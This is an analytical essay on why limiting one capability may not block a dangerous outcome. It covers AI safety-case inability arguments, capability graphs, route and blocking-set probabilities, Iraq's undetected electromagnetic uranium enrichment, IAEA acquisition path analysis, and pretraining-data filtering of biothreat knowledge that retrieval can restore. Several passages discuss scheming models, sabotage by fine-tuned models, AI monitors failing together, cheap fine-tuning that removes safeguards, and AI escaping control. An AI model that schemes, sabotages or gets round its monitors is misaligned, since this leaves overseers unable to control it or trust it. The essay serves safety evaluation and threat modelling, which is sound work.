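# Substitute routes to dangerous outcomes when one AI capability is limited

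## What it means to limit one capability, and when the limit can fail

A single-component bound is a claim that a dangerous outcome cannot happen, or is very unlikely, because one thing it depends on is missing or in short supply. Such claims are common in artificial intelligence (AI) safety. For example, a company might test a new language model, find that it cannot write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software), and conclude that it cannot help an amateur plant malicious software in a water utility's computers. The missing component in this case is a capability of the model, but it could also be a piece of knowledge, a tool, memory, a budget, a human helper or a physical material.

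The company's conclusion follows only if every way into the utility needs an exploit. An amateur with a stolen password does not need one, and a model could help that amateur a good deal by writing convincing phishing emails that trick people into handing over their passwords. The conclusion depends on both what the model can do and what the outcome requires, and testing the model can establish at most what it can do.

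### Inability arguments

The most careful statements of single-component bounds are in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries write them, and AI researchers have adapted the method. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the inability argument as the claim that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. This argument does not rely on safeguards. A developer who relies on filters or monitoring is making a control argument.

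Much ordinary safety practice already takes this form. Under their published safety frameworks, developers test for dangerous capabilities and treat the absence of those capabilities as reassurance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies this as an implicit argument that the system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as a sample safety claim.

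Clymer and colleagues set out the standard steps. A red team, whose job is to attack or misuse the system, lists the strategies by which a user or the system itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable, and chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. Evaluators fine-tune the system, training it further on examples of the tasks done well, to draw out any ability it has not shown, and then run the tests. If the system still fails, that counts as evidence of inability. In one of their examples, a terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed weapon instructions, and the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of related questions correctly. In another, an AI system copies itself across the internet and earns money, and the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

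*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to cyberattacks. Each of its risk models names an actor, a method and a target, for example a technical non-expert who looks for software flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer must show that the AI system does not raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Because nobody can test everything, developers using the template should evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. The reasoning is that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern for the others.

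That inference assumes a single scale of difficulty. It is sound when the harder attack includes everything in the easier one, plus more. It is weaker when the harder attack uses different components, because a model can do well at work that experts find hard and still be poor at work that beginners find easy. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap, listing "Have we identified all relevant risk models?" among the questions that often remain unanswered. They say dealing with this uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

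Clymer and colleagues also expect red teams to miss strategies, so the developer has to argue that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real adversaries at finding them. In particular, a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. To compensate, they propose a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task. A better scaffold is then unlikely to make the model succeed at the full task. This margin protects against improvement along the route that the evaluators tested, but not against a route that never uses the tested capability.

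### Capability graphs and the claim of necessity

Choosing proxy tasks requires assumptions about which capabilities depend on which others. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) represent these dependencies as a capability graph, in which arrows connect capabilities without forming loops. Evaluators define and run tasks that measure the capabilities in the graph, convert the results into probabilities, and combine these into an overall probability that the system has the capability at the top. They add that, in practice, evaluators usually don't draw the graph.

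The arrows are less precisely defined than they look in the diagrams. Balesni and colleagues say that they stand for "dependencies or influences". Engineers of self-driving cars also use capability graphs, but give them a stricter meaning. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) breaks each driving manoeuvre down into the capabilities required to perform it. If the graph makes lane detection a requirement for lane keeping, a car that cannot detect lane markings cannot keep its lane. The engineers can say this with some confidence because they built the car and know whether any other part could do the job, but nobody knows all the ways to attack a utility that thoroughly.

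An inability argument needs the strict meaning. Its premises are that the system lacks component C and that the outcome requires C. Capability tests address only the first premise. Even if the tests were perfect, the second would still be an assumption about the world, and a single route to the outcome without C would refute it.

Balesni and colleagues study scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They treat the ability to think of scheming and carry it out as "a prerequisite for all harmful behaviors from scheming models", so a system without that ability does not pose this particular danger. But they also point out that a malicious person, or another AI system, could fine-tune a model to insert security flaws into critical software, even if the model could not have devised the plan itself. They do not count this as scheming,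 so their claim about the prerequisite still holds, but a model without the ability to scheme could still sabotage the software.

Their formula has the same boundary. They write the probability of an unacceptable outcome from scheming as

P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it will scheme).

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero. Sabotage by a fine-tuned model is a term outside the product, so showing that the system cannot scheme does not change it. Balesni and colleagues therefore want a comprehensive safety case to address such sabotage with further evidence, for instance that nobody has tampered with the training data.

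Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities are necessary for the outcomes that worry them most. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on what an AI system would need to escape human control. It reports disagreement even over whether self-replication is strictly necessary for a narrower danger, systems that replicate and adapt on their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines another claim about necessary capabilities, that severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth.

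*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the arrow the opposite meaning in its capability graphs, where an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to obtain the second. When two arrows lead into the same node, the system needs both capabilities if arrows mean necessity, but only one of them if arrows mean sufficiency. A graph made only of plain arrows can therefore express joint requirements or alternatives, but not both, and real attacks contain both.

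Spera's solution is a connector with several starting points that works only when all of them are present. In his example of a travel-booking system, finding the best price requires the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. He found joint requirements like this in 42.6 percent of multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks, so they are common in AI tool use. He also proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone may reach it together, because each has part of what it requires. His counterexample, which he calls intentionally minimal, uses only three capabilities and one connector. It shows that finding each model and tool safe separately does not establish that the combination is safe.

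### Routes, sufficient sets and blocking sets

Putting alternatives and joint requirements together gives a simple structure. The outcome happens if any one of its routes succeeds (an OR), and a route succeeds only if all of its components are present and working (an AND). Suppose that an attacker has three ways to plant malicious software at the water utility:

- a working exploit, and a connection from the internet to the utility's network
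- a convincing phishing email, and the same connection
- a bought password, and the same connection

Each of these pairs is a sufficient set, meaning a set of components that are together enough for the outcome but are no longer enough if any one is removed.

A blocking set is a set of components whose removal closes every route, which means it shares at least one member with every sufficient set. The connection is a blocking set by itself. The exploit, the email and the password form another, because a defender who removes all three leaves nothing to send over the connection. A single-component bound holds only if that component belongs to every sufficient set. The connection belongs to all three sufficient sets, but the exploit belongs to only one, so the company in the opening example has closed one of the three routes.

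Safety engineers have long reasoned this way. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted "top event", such as damage to a reactor core, and work back through AND and OR gates to the failures that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of fault tree analysis to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

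The term "cut set" has different meanings in fault-tree analysis and graph theory. Fault-tree texts use "minimal cut set" for what we call a sufficient set. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Minimal Cut Set Approach* defines it as the smallest combination of failures that will cause the top event if they all occur. In graph theory, a cut set is a set of links whose removal separates one part of a network from another, which is much closer to a blocking set. Fault-tree texts call a blocking set a "path set". *CutSets for ETA and FTA*, a technical note on the method, gives an example with the same structure as the water utility. It has two minimal path sets, one with a single event and the other with three, and preventing all the events in either set guarantees that the safety barrier holds.

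The conclusion that limiting one component blocks an outcome depends on a complete list of routes to that outcome. Cutting the internet connection may block every listed route, but it does not stop an employee from carrying malicious software into the building on a USB stick. Spera's mathematics similarly requires someone to supply all the rules by which capabilities combine, after which a short computation finds everything a system can reach. Balesni and colleagues explicitly assume that the capability graph is complete and say that no agreed procedure exists for checking this.

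AI may also create new routes while analysts are still listing the existing ones. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that fault trees of separate component failures can be inadequate because an AI system can generate failure paths that the analysts did not include. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concludes that blocking an essential step can lower the risk of the pathway it belongs to, but that a claim about overall risk also requires examining the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

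### How much a closed route is worth

A limit that fails to block every route may still lower the risk, and a short calculation shows by how much. Write p_r for the probability that route r succeeds. If the routes succeed or fail independently of one another, the outcome is avoided only when all of them fail, so its probability is

p = 1 − ∏(1 − p_r),

where ∏ means that the terms for all the routes are multiplied together. Give the exploit route a probability of 0.2 and the other two 0.1 each. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, and the total risk is 0.352.

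Closing the exploit route lowers the risk to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. This is a reduction of a little under half, even though the exploit route's probability of success equaled the sum of the other two. Removing the connection lowers the risk to 0 if the list of routes is complete. If the USB stick is added to the list, the remaining risk is the probability that that route succeeds.

The formula relies heavily on the routes being independent, and a shared component is one thing that can make them dependent. The calculation above assumed the connection was open. Suppose it is open only half the time, and that while it is open the routes succeed with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Each route has the same overall chance as before, but the total drops from 0.352 to 0.308 because all three fail together when the connection is closed.

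Dependence can go further in either direction. At one extreme, the weaker routes succeed only in circumstances where the best one would have succeeded too, as might happen if success depended entirely on whether the utility's staff were paying attention. The weaker routes then add nothing to the total probability of success while the best route is open. At the other extreme, the routes work against different kinds of target and never succeed in the same circumstances, so their probabilities add up. The true total always lies between the best route's probability and this sum.

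| Assumption about the three routes | Risk with all open | Risk with the best closed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.352 | 0.19 |
| Succeed and fail together as far as possible | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Never succeed in the same circumstances | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Independent, and the actor moves effort to the open routes | 0.352 | 0.271 |

The last row covers an attacker who responds when the exploit route closes. Suppose that each probability is the chance of success from one month of work, and that the attacker has three months, one for each route. When the exploit route closes, the attacker uses the freed month for a second, independent try at one of the other routes. That makes three tries at 0.1, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which cancels exactly half of the defender's gain. It would cancel none of the gain if the second try ran into the same obstacle as the first. The starting risk also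 depends on the attacker. Someone able to make three independent tries at the exploit route would have spent all three months on it from the outset, for a risk of 0.488.

Shared causes of failure make alternative routes less useful to an attacker, but they also weaken a defence that relies on several barriers along one route. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an AI agent whose work is checked by two AI monitors, so that all three models must misbehave before a catastrophe can happen. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If any trick that fools one model fools the others too, they fail together one time in ten. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

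Multiplying probabilities along a route has produced at least one estimate far below the test evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assigns a probability to each phase of a cyberattack, given that the earlier phases succeeded, and multiplies them. For one type of attack, this gives a 0.084 probability that the whole attack succeeds, while separate test evidence puts it at 0.60. The paper reports the sevenfold difference as an open modelling question. A single probability per phase can easily leave out retries and alternative methods within that phase, which would make the product too low. The same difficulty applies to models of biological attacks, which also divide an attack into stages.

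### Bottleneck analysis

Analysts who cannot examine every component look for the ones that hold an attacker back most. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) define a bottleneck as a stage of an attack that is significantly difficult for the attacker and so gives the defender a better chance to disrupt it. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack. They used incident records and expert estimates to find which stages of each type require the most time, effort and knowledge. They argue that model evaluations should concentrate on those stages and measure how much a model reduces the time, effort and knowledge needed.

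If an attack has three stages that must all succeed, with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, its overall chance of success is their product, 0.081. An AI system that makes one of the easy stages certain raises the overall chance to 0.09. A system that raises the hard stage's chance to 0.5 raises the overall chance to 0.405. A general score for cyber skill would not distinguish between the two systems.

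However, a stage that is a bottleneck in one attack may be absent from another. Finding an unknown software flaw is the hard part of an attack that relies on one, but an attacker with a bought password can skip that step. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the resources that different stages require. They compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians price to measure inflation, and they intend to keep updating it. A fixed basket overstates the rise in the cost of living because shoppers switch to goods that have become relatively cheap. Similarly, a fixed list of attacks would overstate the protection that a difficult stage provides, because attackers can switch to attacks that avoid it.

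A later research agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), lists bottleneck analysis among its foundational projects and asks how new capabilities, including AI tools, might remove or shift the limits on attackers. In the method that Wisakanto and colleagues developed, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors look beyond a system's capabilities to its domain knowledge, its affordances (the tools and access through which it can act) and the areas of life it could affect, and consider how each could act as a bottleneck. This wider view is useful because a substitute often comes from a different category than the component it replaces. A search engine, for example, is an affordance that can supply missing knowledge.

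### Full and partial substitutes

A substitute is a component that does the work of a missing or weak one. A full substitute does all of that work, so the route remains as likely to succeed as before. A partial substitute does less of it, or does it less often. Suppose that the amateur, whose model cannot write exploits, finds a programmer whose exploits give the route a 0.15 chance of success, down from 0.2. The total risk is then 0.31. It would have been 0.19 without a substitute and 0.352 with a full one. The limit on the model still reduces the risk, but the programmer's help undoes most of the intended reduction.

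A limit on one capability should be judged by how much money, time and skill a substitute would take, how much risk of discovery it would carry, and who could manage it. Asking only whether a substitute is possible is too weak a test, because a large enough team of human experts could replace almost any capability that a present-day model lacks, and hardly any limit would hold. If the substitute takes twenty specialists a year of work, the limit may still stop an amateur but make no difference to a government. Goemans and colleagues allow for this by naming the actor in the claim. To judge what counts as help, they want evaluators to know how well people of different skill levels perform with internet search alone.

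The time and money an attack requires also change. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, and that this barrier shrinks as AI takes over parts of the work. A bound that relies on an attack taking too much time or money therefore applies only to a particular actor at a particular time, and somebody has to check it again when those requirements fall. A bound that relies on a missing tool also needs rechecking. Balesni and colleagues warn that such arguments become harder to make as systems grow more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could obtain tools or access its operator never meant to provide.

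Three kinds of substitution matter most for AI systems. Written notes and other external memory can replace recall. Tools such as web search can replace knowledge the model lacks. Repeated attempts can replace reliability if a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each substitution adds a requirement that a defender might be able to control. Notes need lasting storage, search needs access to a source that has the answer, and repeated attempts need a setting where failure has little consequence.

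## Iraq's uranium enrichment: export controls and an older method

Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme of the 1980s is a well-documented case in which a limit on one technology left another open. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Iraq worked on several enrichment methods at once and got furthest with electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States used in the 1940s for its first atomic bombs and abandoned soon after the war.

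### What the controls covered

Export controls require a company to obtain a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. Davis and Kay, who had both served on inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that these controls covered specialised materials and machines for gas centrifuges, a more modern enrichment method. The controls did not cover anything the electromagnetic method required, so any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools and components. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have alerted intelligence agencies.

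The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives two reasons why governments worried so little about this method. Neither the Americans nor the Russians believed that any country would choose such an outdated technology. Intelligence agencies also assumed that they would detect a plant early if it was so large and used so much power. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error by national agencies, independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations (UN) body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. The experts also had not considered how much modern equipment could improve on the method's wartime performance.

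Export controls do not fully explain why Iraq turned to the older method. Iraqi scientists began exploring it in 1982, confident that they already had the necessary skills, and started work on centrifuges, gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment and laser separation at the same time. Inspectors found that Iraq had still obtained an abundance of controlled centrifuge materials and machines from Western suppliers. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, the US Department of Commerce alone licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. The clearest sign that supply restrictions influenced Iraq's choices is that the Iraqis told inspectors they had dropped gaseous diffusion partly because buying the supplies would attract attention.

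An earlier attempt to limit Iraq's options had a similar result. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who appears to have led the nuclear programme, told inspectors that the government then switched from reactors, which can produce plutonium, to uranium enrichment, another source of fissile material. Iraq's intentions for Osirak remain unknown, so it is unclear whether the bombing closed a route that Iraq planned to use.

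### What inspectors found in 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. Inspectors visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site, while Iraqi scientists built several generations of electromagnetic equipment elsewhere on the site. In practice, the inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. In its worldwide statement for 1990, the IAEA considered it reasonable to conclude that the material under its safeguards had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for (quoted in Mayhew, 2021, *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*). That conclusion did not cover material or plants that a government had kept secret.

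After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. The first team visited Tarmiya, a large site north of Baghdad, and ruled out the centrifuge and missile work that analysts had suspected there. A defector then described a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. On 28 June 1991, inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound west of Baghdad and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying equipment away. Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes under heavy pressure from the UN.

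The main hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 electromagnetic separators. When the war began, eight were running and workers were assembling 17 more. They had installed about one a month since January 1990, and at that pace the hall would have been full in about 1996. One of the eight was available only 15 to 25 percent of the time, compared with the 55 percent planned in the design. By Iraq's account, Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, while the design called for more than 90 percent.

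At full performance the plant could have made enough material for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have reached that level, although they thought highly of its engineers. They put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb, and Mayhew cites an estimate that the programme could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993. About a ninth of the plant's machines were running, so these forecasts are much less certain than the finding that the programme had reached industrial scale undetected.

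### What the older method cost

Davis and Kay estimate that the whole nuclear programme, including the centrifuge and weapon-design work, cost $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Tarmiya alone would have cost an estimated $2–3 billion, and Iraq was building a duplicate at Ash Sharqat in the north. A 175-megawatt substation supplied the Tarmiya site. Iraq took about nine years to get from the first experiments to eight working production machines.

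Few governments, and probably no terrorist group, could have paid for this substitute. Iraq could, and it also had abundant cheap hydroelectric capacity that stood idle much of the time, so the method's heavy use of electricity was less of an obstacle there than elsewhere. The protection from export controls therefore depended on who was trying to enrich uranium. Although the plant at Tarmiya was large, analysts identified the site as suspicious only during the war, and they misjudged its purpose. Its importance became clear after an American aircraft, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment.

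### From declared material to acquisition paths

After the discovery, the IAEA, which had concentrated on whether a state's declarations were correct, also began checking whether they were complete. Mayhew points out that it had always had the legal authority to do this but had rarely used it. In 1992 the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations as well. A reform effort called Programme 93+2 followed, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information about a state's nuclear activities and access to more places.

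Inspectors also needed a way to decide where to look. Acquisition path analysis is a structured method for identifying the technically plausible paths by which a state could obtain weapons-usable nuclear material. In the IAEA's analysis, the steps along a path can take place at declared or secret facilities. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) traces such analysis to the 1980s, when staff examined how material might leave an individual facility. The later version covers the whole state.

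Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, list the four steps in the IAEA's internal guide:

1. Gather information about the state's past, present and planned nuclear capabilities.
2. Identify the technically plausible paths and draw them.
3. Assess the state's ability to carry out each step of each path.
4. Estimate how long each path would take.

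According to Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*, a path is plausible if the state could use it to acquire a "significant quantity" of weapons-usable material within five years. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which a bomb cannot be ruled out.

The IAEA then sets a detection goal, which it calls a technical objective, for each step. In its example, a state diverts uranium from a declared plant, prepares it at a hidden site, irradiates it in a declared research reactor to make plutonium, and separates the plutonium at an undeclared facility. Inspectors need to notice only one of these four steps. If the chances of noticing each step are independent, they combine in the same way as the chances of separate routes succeeding, so a modest chance at each step can produce a high chance of noticing at least one.

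Inspectors give some objectives more effort than others. They consider the state's capabilities, how close the material is to a usable form, how well the IAEA can detect the step, and how many paths the objective covers. The last factor favours steps that many routes share. By the end of 2019, the IAEA had inspection plans tailored to 132 individual states, according to Bytchkov and Cooley.

### A worked example

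Clemens Listner and colleagues turned path analysis into a formal model, described in their 2015 paper *Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified* in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*. The model is a network in which the points are forms of nuclear material and the links are ways of turning one form into another. A link can be diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, work in a hidden facility, or secret import. If a state has no enrichment plant, the modeller removes the links for misusing one. The links for hidden enrichment, which would cover an undeclared plant like Tarmiya, stay in every state's model.

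Experts grade each link from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the link's length, and a path's length is the sum of its links. For a hypothetical state with a large civil nuclear industry, the software found 2,060 plausible paths. Listner and colleagues selected 21 for closer study, including these four:

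| Rank | Path | Length | Value to the state | Detection target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secretly import weapons-usable uranium | 2.33 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 5 | Divert low-enriched uranium and misuse a declared enrichment plant | 3.00 | 0.78 | 88% |
| 125 | Divert raw uranium, then process and enrich it in hidden facilities | 6.00 | 0.39 | 78% |
| 1,509 | Combine eight steps in hidden and declared facilities | 12.00 | 0.19 | 64% |

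The value of a path is the shortest path's length divided by its own, so a path twice as long is worth half as much. The detection targets follow from a simple model of deterrence. A state that takes a path worth d gains d if nobody notices and loses b if inspectors catch it. The path stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection exceeds

d / (d + b).

The IAEA has in the past treated a 90 percent chance of detection as sufficient for the most sensitive facilities. Applying that figure to the top-ranked path, where d is 1, makes b equal to 1/9, which then sets the targets for the other paths. This assumes that being caught would harm the state only a ninth as much as success by the easiest path would benefit it. If the harm and the benefit were equal, the target for that path would be 50 percent. The numbers therefore help inspectors compare paths under one set of assumptions,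 but they do not measure how much detection would deter a real government.

### Fissile material as the shared component

Removing one enrichment technology would not have closed every route, so no single enrichment technology was a blocking set. Perfect controls on centrifuges would have left the electromagnetic method open. Controlling every enrichment method would not have been enough either, because eight of the 21 paths in the example end in plutonium, and the top-ranked path is importing material that someone else has already enriched.

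Every route to a nuclear weapon requires fissile material. This requirement comes from physics, so a new enrichment method would not remove it. Fissile material is also usually the hardest component to get. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* calls producing the fuel the greatest challenge in making a bomb. The IAEA's path analysis accordingly covers the steps up to weapons-usable material, but not the design and construction of the weapon.

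A component can be a blocking set and still be hard to remove. Fissile material can be made in several ways, so denying it to a state still means closing or watching all of them. But focusing on the material gives inspectors something physical to look for, which they can weigh, measure and account for once they know where it is. They could not do this with the uranium at Tarmiya because they did not know the plant existed.

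### Judgement and missing paths

Bytchkov and Cooley, who wrote for a Russian-American expert dialogue on safeguards, object that the results depend on judgement. A different group of IAEA staff evaluates each state and must estimate its technical capabilities and how long it would need to develop one it lacks, so two groups could judge similar states differently. The plans based on these evaluations are internal, so neither outside experts nor the states themselves can check them, and nobody has independently assessed whether they work. Some IAEA members raised related doubts about objectivity in a dispute that began in 2012.

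The IAEA replied in 2014 that the analysis considers only technical possibilities, not a state's intentions, and that all groups follow uniform procedures. It has since developed software to make the work more consistent. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that each group uses to apply the same coverage goals and calculate the minimum inspection effort needed to meet them. The tool should reduce differences in how groups handle the same information, but it cannot check whether their estimates of a state's abilities are right.

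The estimates are weakest for hidden facilities. The INMM paper reports that its results depend heavily on the assumed chance of detecting secret activity. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, an earlier paper by Listner, Canty and colleagues, describes estimating this chance as an unsolved problem and offers four approaches. Analysts could borrow the 90 percent figure from declared facilities and scale it down when they use fewer measures, but they could hardly validate the result. They could use Bayes' theorem, which requires a prior probability that the state is cheating. They could count past successes and failures, but there are few known cases. Or they could estimate the errors at each stage of the IAEA's information analysis, but they would still need a number for every stage.

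If inspectors apply half of their measures, they have a 45 percent chance of detecting a given hidden activity under the first approach. The path ranked 125th has three hidden steps. If the chances are independent, inspectors detect at least one step with probability 1 − 0.55³, or 83 percent, which exceeds the 78 percent target. If one mistaken belief causes them to miss all three together, the chance stays at 45 percent. The second case is closer to what happened in Iraq, where the whole project escaped detection because of the belief that nobody would use the electromagnetic method.

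The same belief illustrates the problem of paths that nobody has thought of. The formal model partly addresses this problem by labelling a link "hidden enrichment" without naming a method, so the link also covers forgotten methods. However, experts who have dismissed a method will not consider it when they grade the link, and inspectors may not recognise its signs. The IAEA also has a general objective of detecting any undeclared nuclear material or activity in a state, whether or not it belongs to a listed path.

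The five-year limit can also exclude a path. Iraq began its electromagnetic work in 1982 and still lacked enough material for a bomb in 1991, so judging by its actual progress, the limit would have excluded this path at the start. If the estimate of a weapon by autumn 1993 is right, Iraq came within five years of a weapon only in about 1988. Bytchkov and Cooley report that the IAEA, in its updated guidance, now instructs evaluators to check whether each state's path analysis is still valid.

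## Dangerous knowledge removed from training data and supplied by search

A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it practises predicting text from a huge collection of documents. If the developer leaves out the documents on a dangerous subject, the model may know too little to help anyone with it. This single-component bound relies on the model lacking knowledge, which a search tool could supply by finding the same documents.

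Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, but people who download a model can remove such screens and fine-tune the model. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the model on a batch of text, have usually been enough to undo safeguards that developers added after pretraining. Those safeguards mostly hide knowledge that the model still has. If developers filtered the subject out of the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model.

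### The Deep Ignorance models

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design and amount of training, so the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

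The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms typical of papers on biological threats and keeps those that contain fewer than two of them. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, gives the number of terms as about 6,000. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents pass this stage. A small classifier then scores the rest, and the researchers discard those above a threshold. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing power that training required.

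The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The "strong" version removed every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 percent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage of training on higher-quality text. The "weak" version did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 percent.

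O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons project would require. A test-taker who knows no biology can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent by guessing at random. The researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored well below the unfiltered model on the first version and no better than chance on the second, while their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

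The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, making two passes through 24,453 papers of the kind the filter removes. EleutherAI reports that all the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. Models with a safeguard added after pretraining returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text also undid that safeguard, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

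This resistance is strong compared with earlier methods, but the computing needed to overcome it is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50. They treat a run of that size as enough to reverse the safeguard. That is hard to reconcile with the gap that EleutherAI found at the end of such a run, but a few more runs would still cost very little. Suitable text is probably the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they expect genuinely hazardous material to be harder to assemble.

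Filtering works better for some kinds of content than for others. Other teams filtered toxic text out of pretraining data and sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact. Results also depend on the details of the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

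### Taking the test with the book open

To test what happens when a filtered model can look things up, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the same collection. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that nonexperts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Every model took the test twice, once with the question alone (closed-book) and once with the abstract in the prompt (open-book).

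The filtered models scored close to random guessing on closed-book questions, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given a passage to consult (open-book). EleutherAI suggests that a small gap may remain because the best answers draw on both the passage and what the model already knows.

For questions like these, a passage is therefore close to a full substitute for learned knowledge. Supplying one also takes far less effort than fine-tuning, which required thousands of papers and several hours on specialised chips and still left a gap. The two results come from different sets of questions, so the sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable.

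The researchers gave the models the right passage, which a real search tool may fail to find. EleutherAI compares the open-book test to a search system with perfect retrieval and no irrelevant or contradictory results. The test measures how well a filtered model can use a document it is given, but provides little evidence about whether the model could find that document itself.

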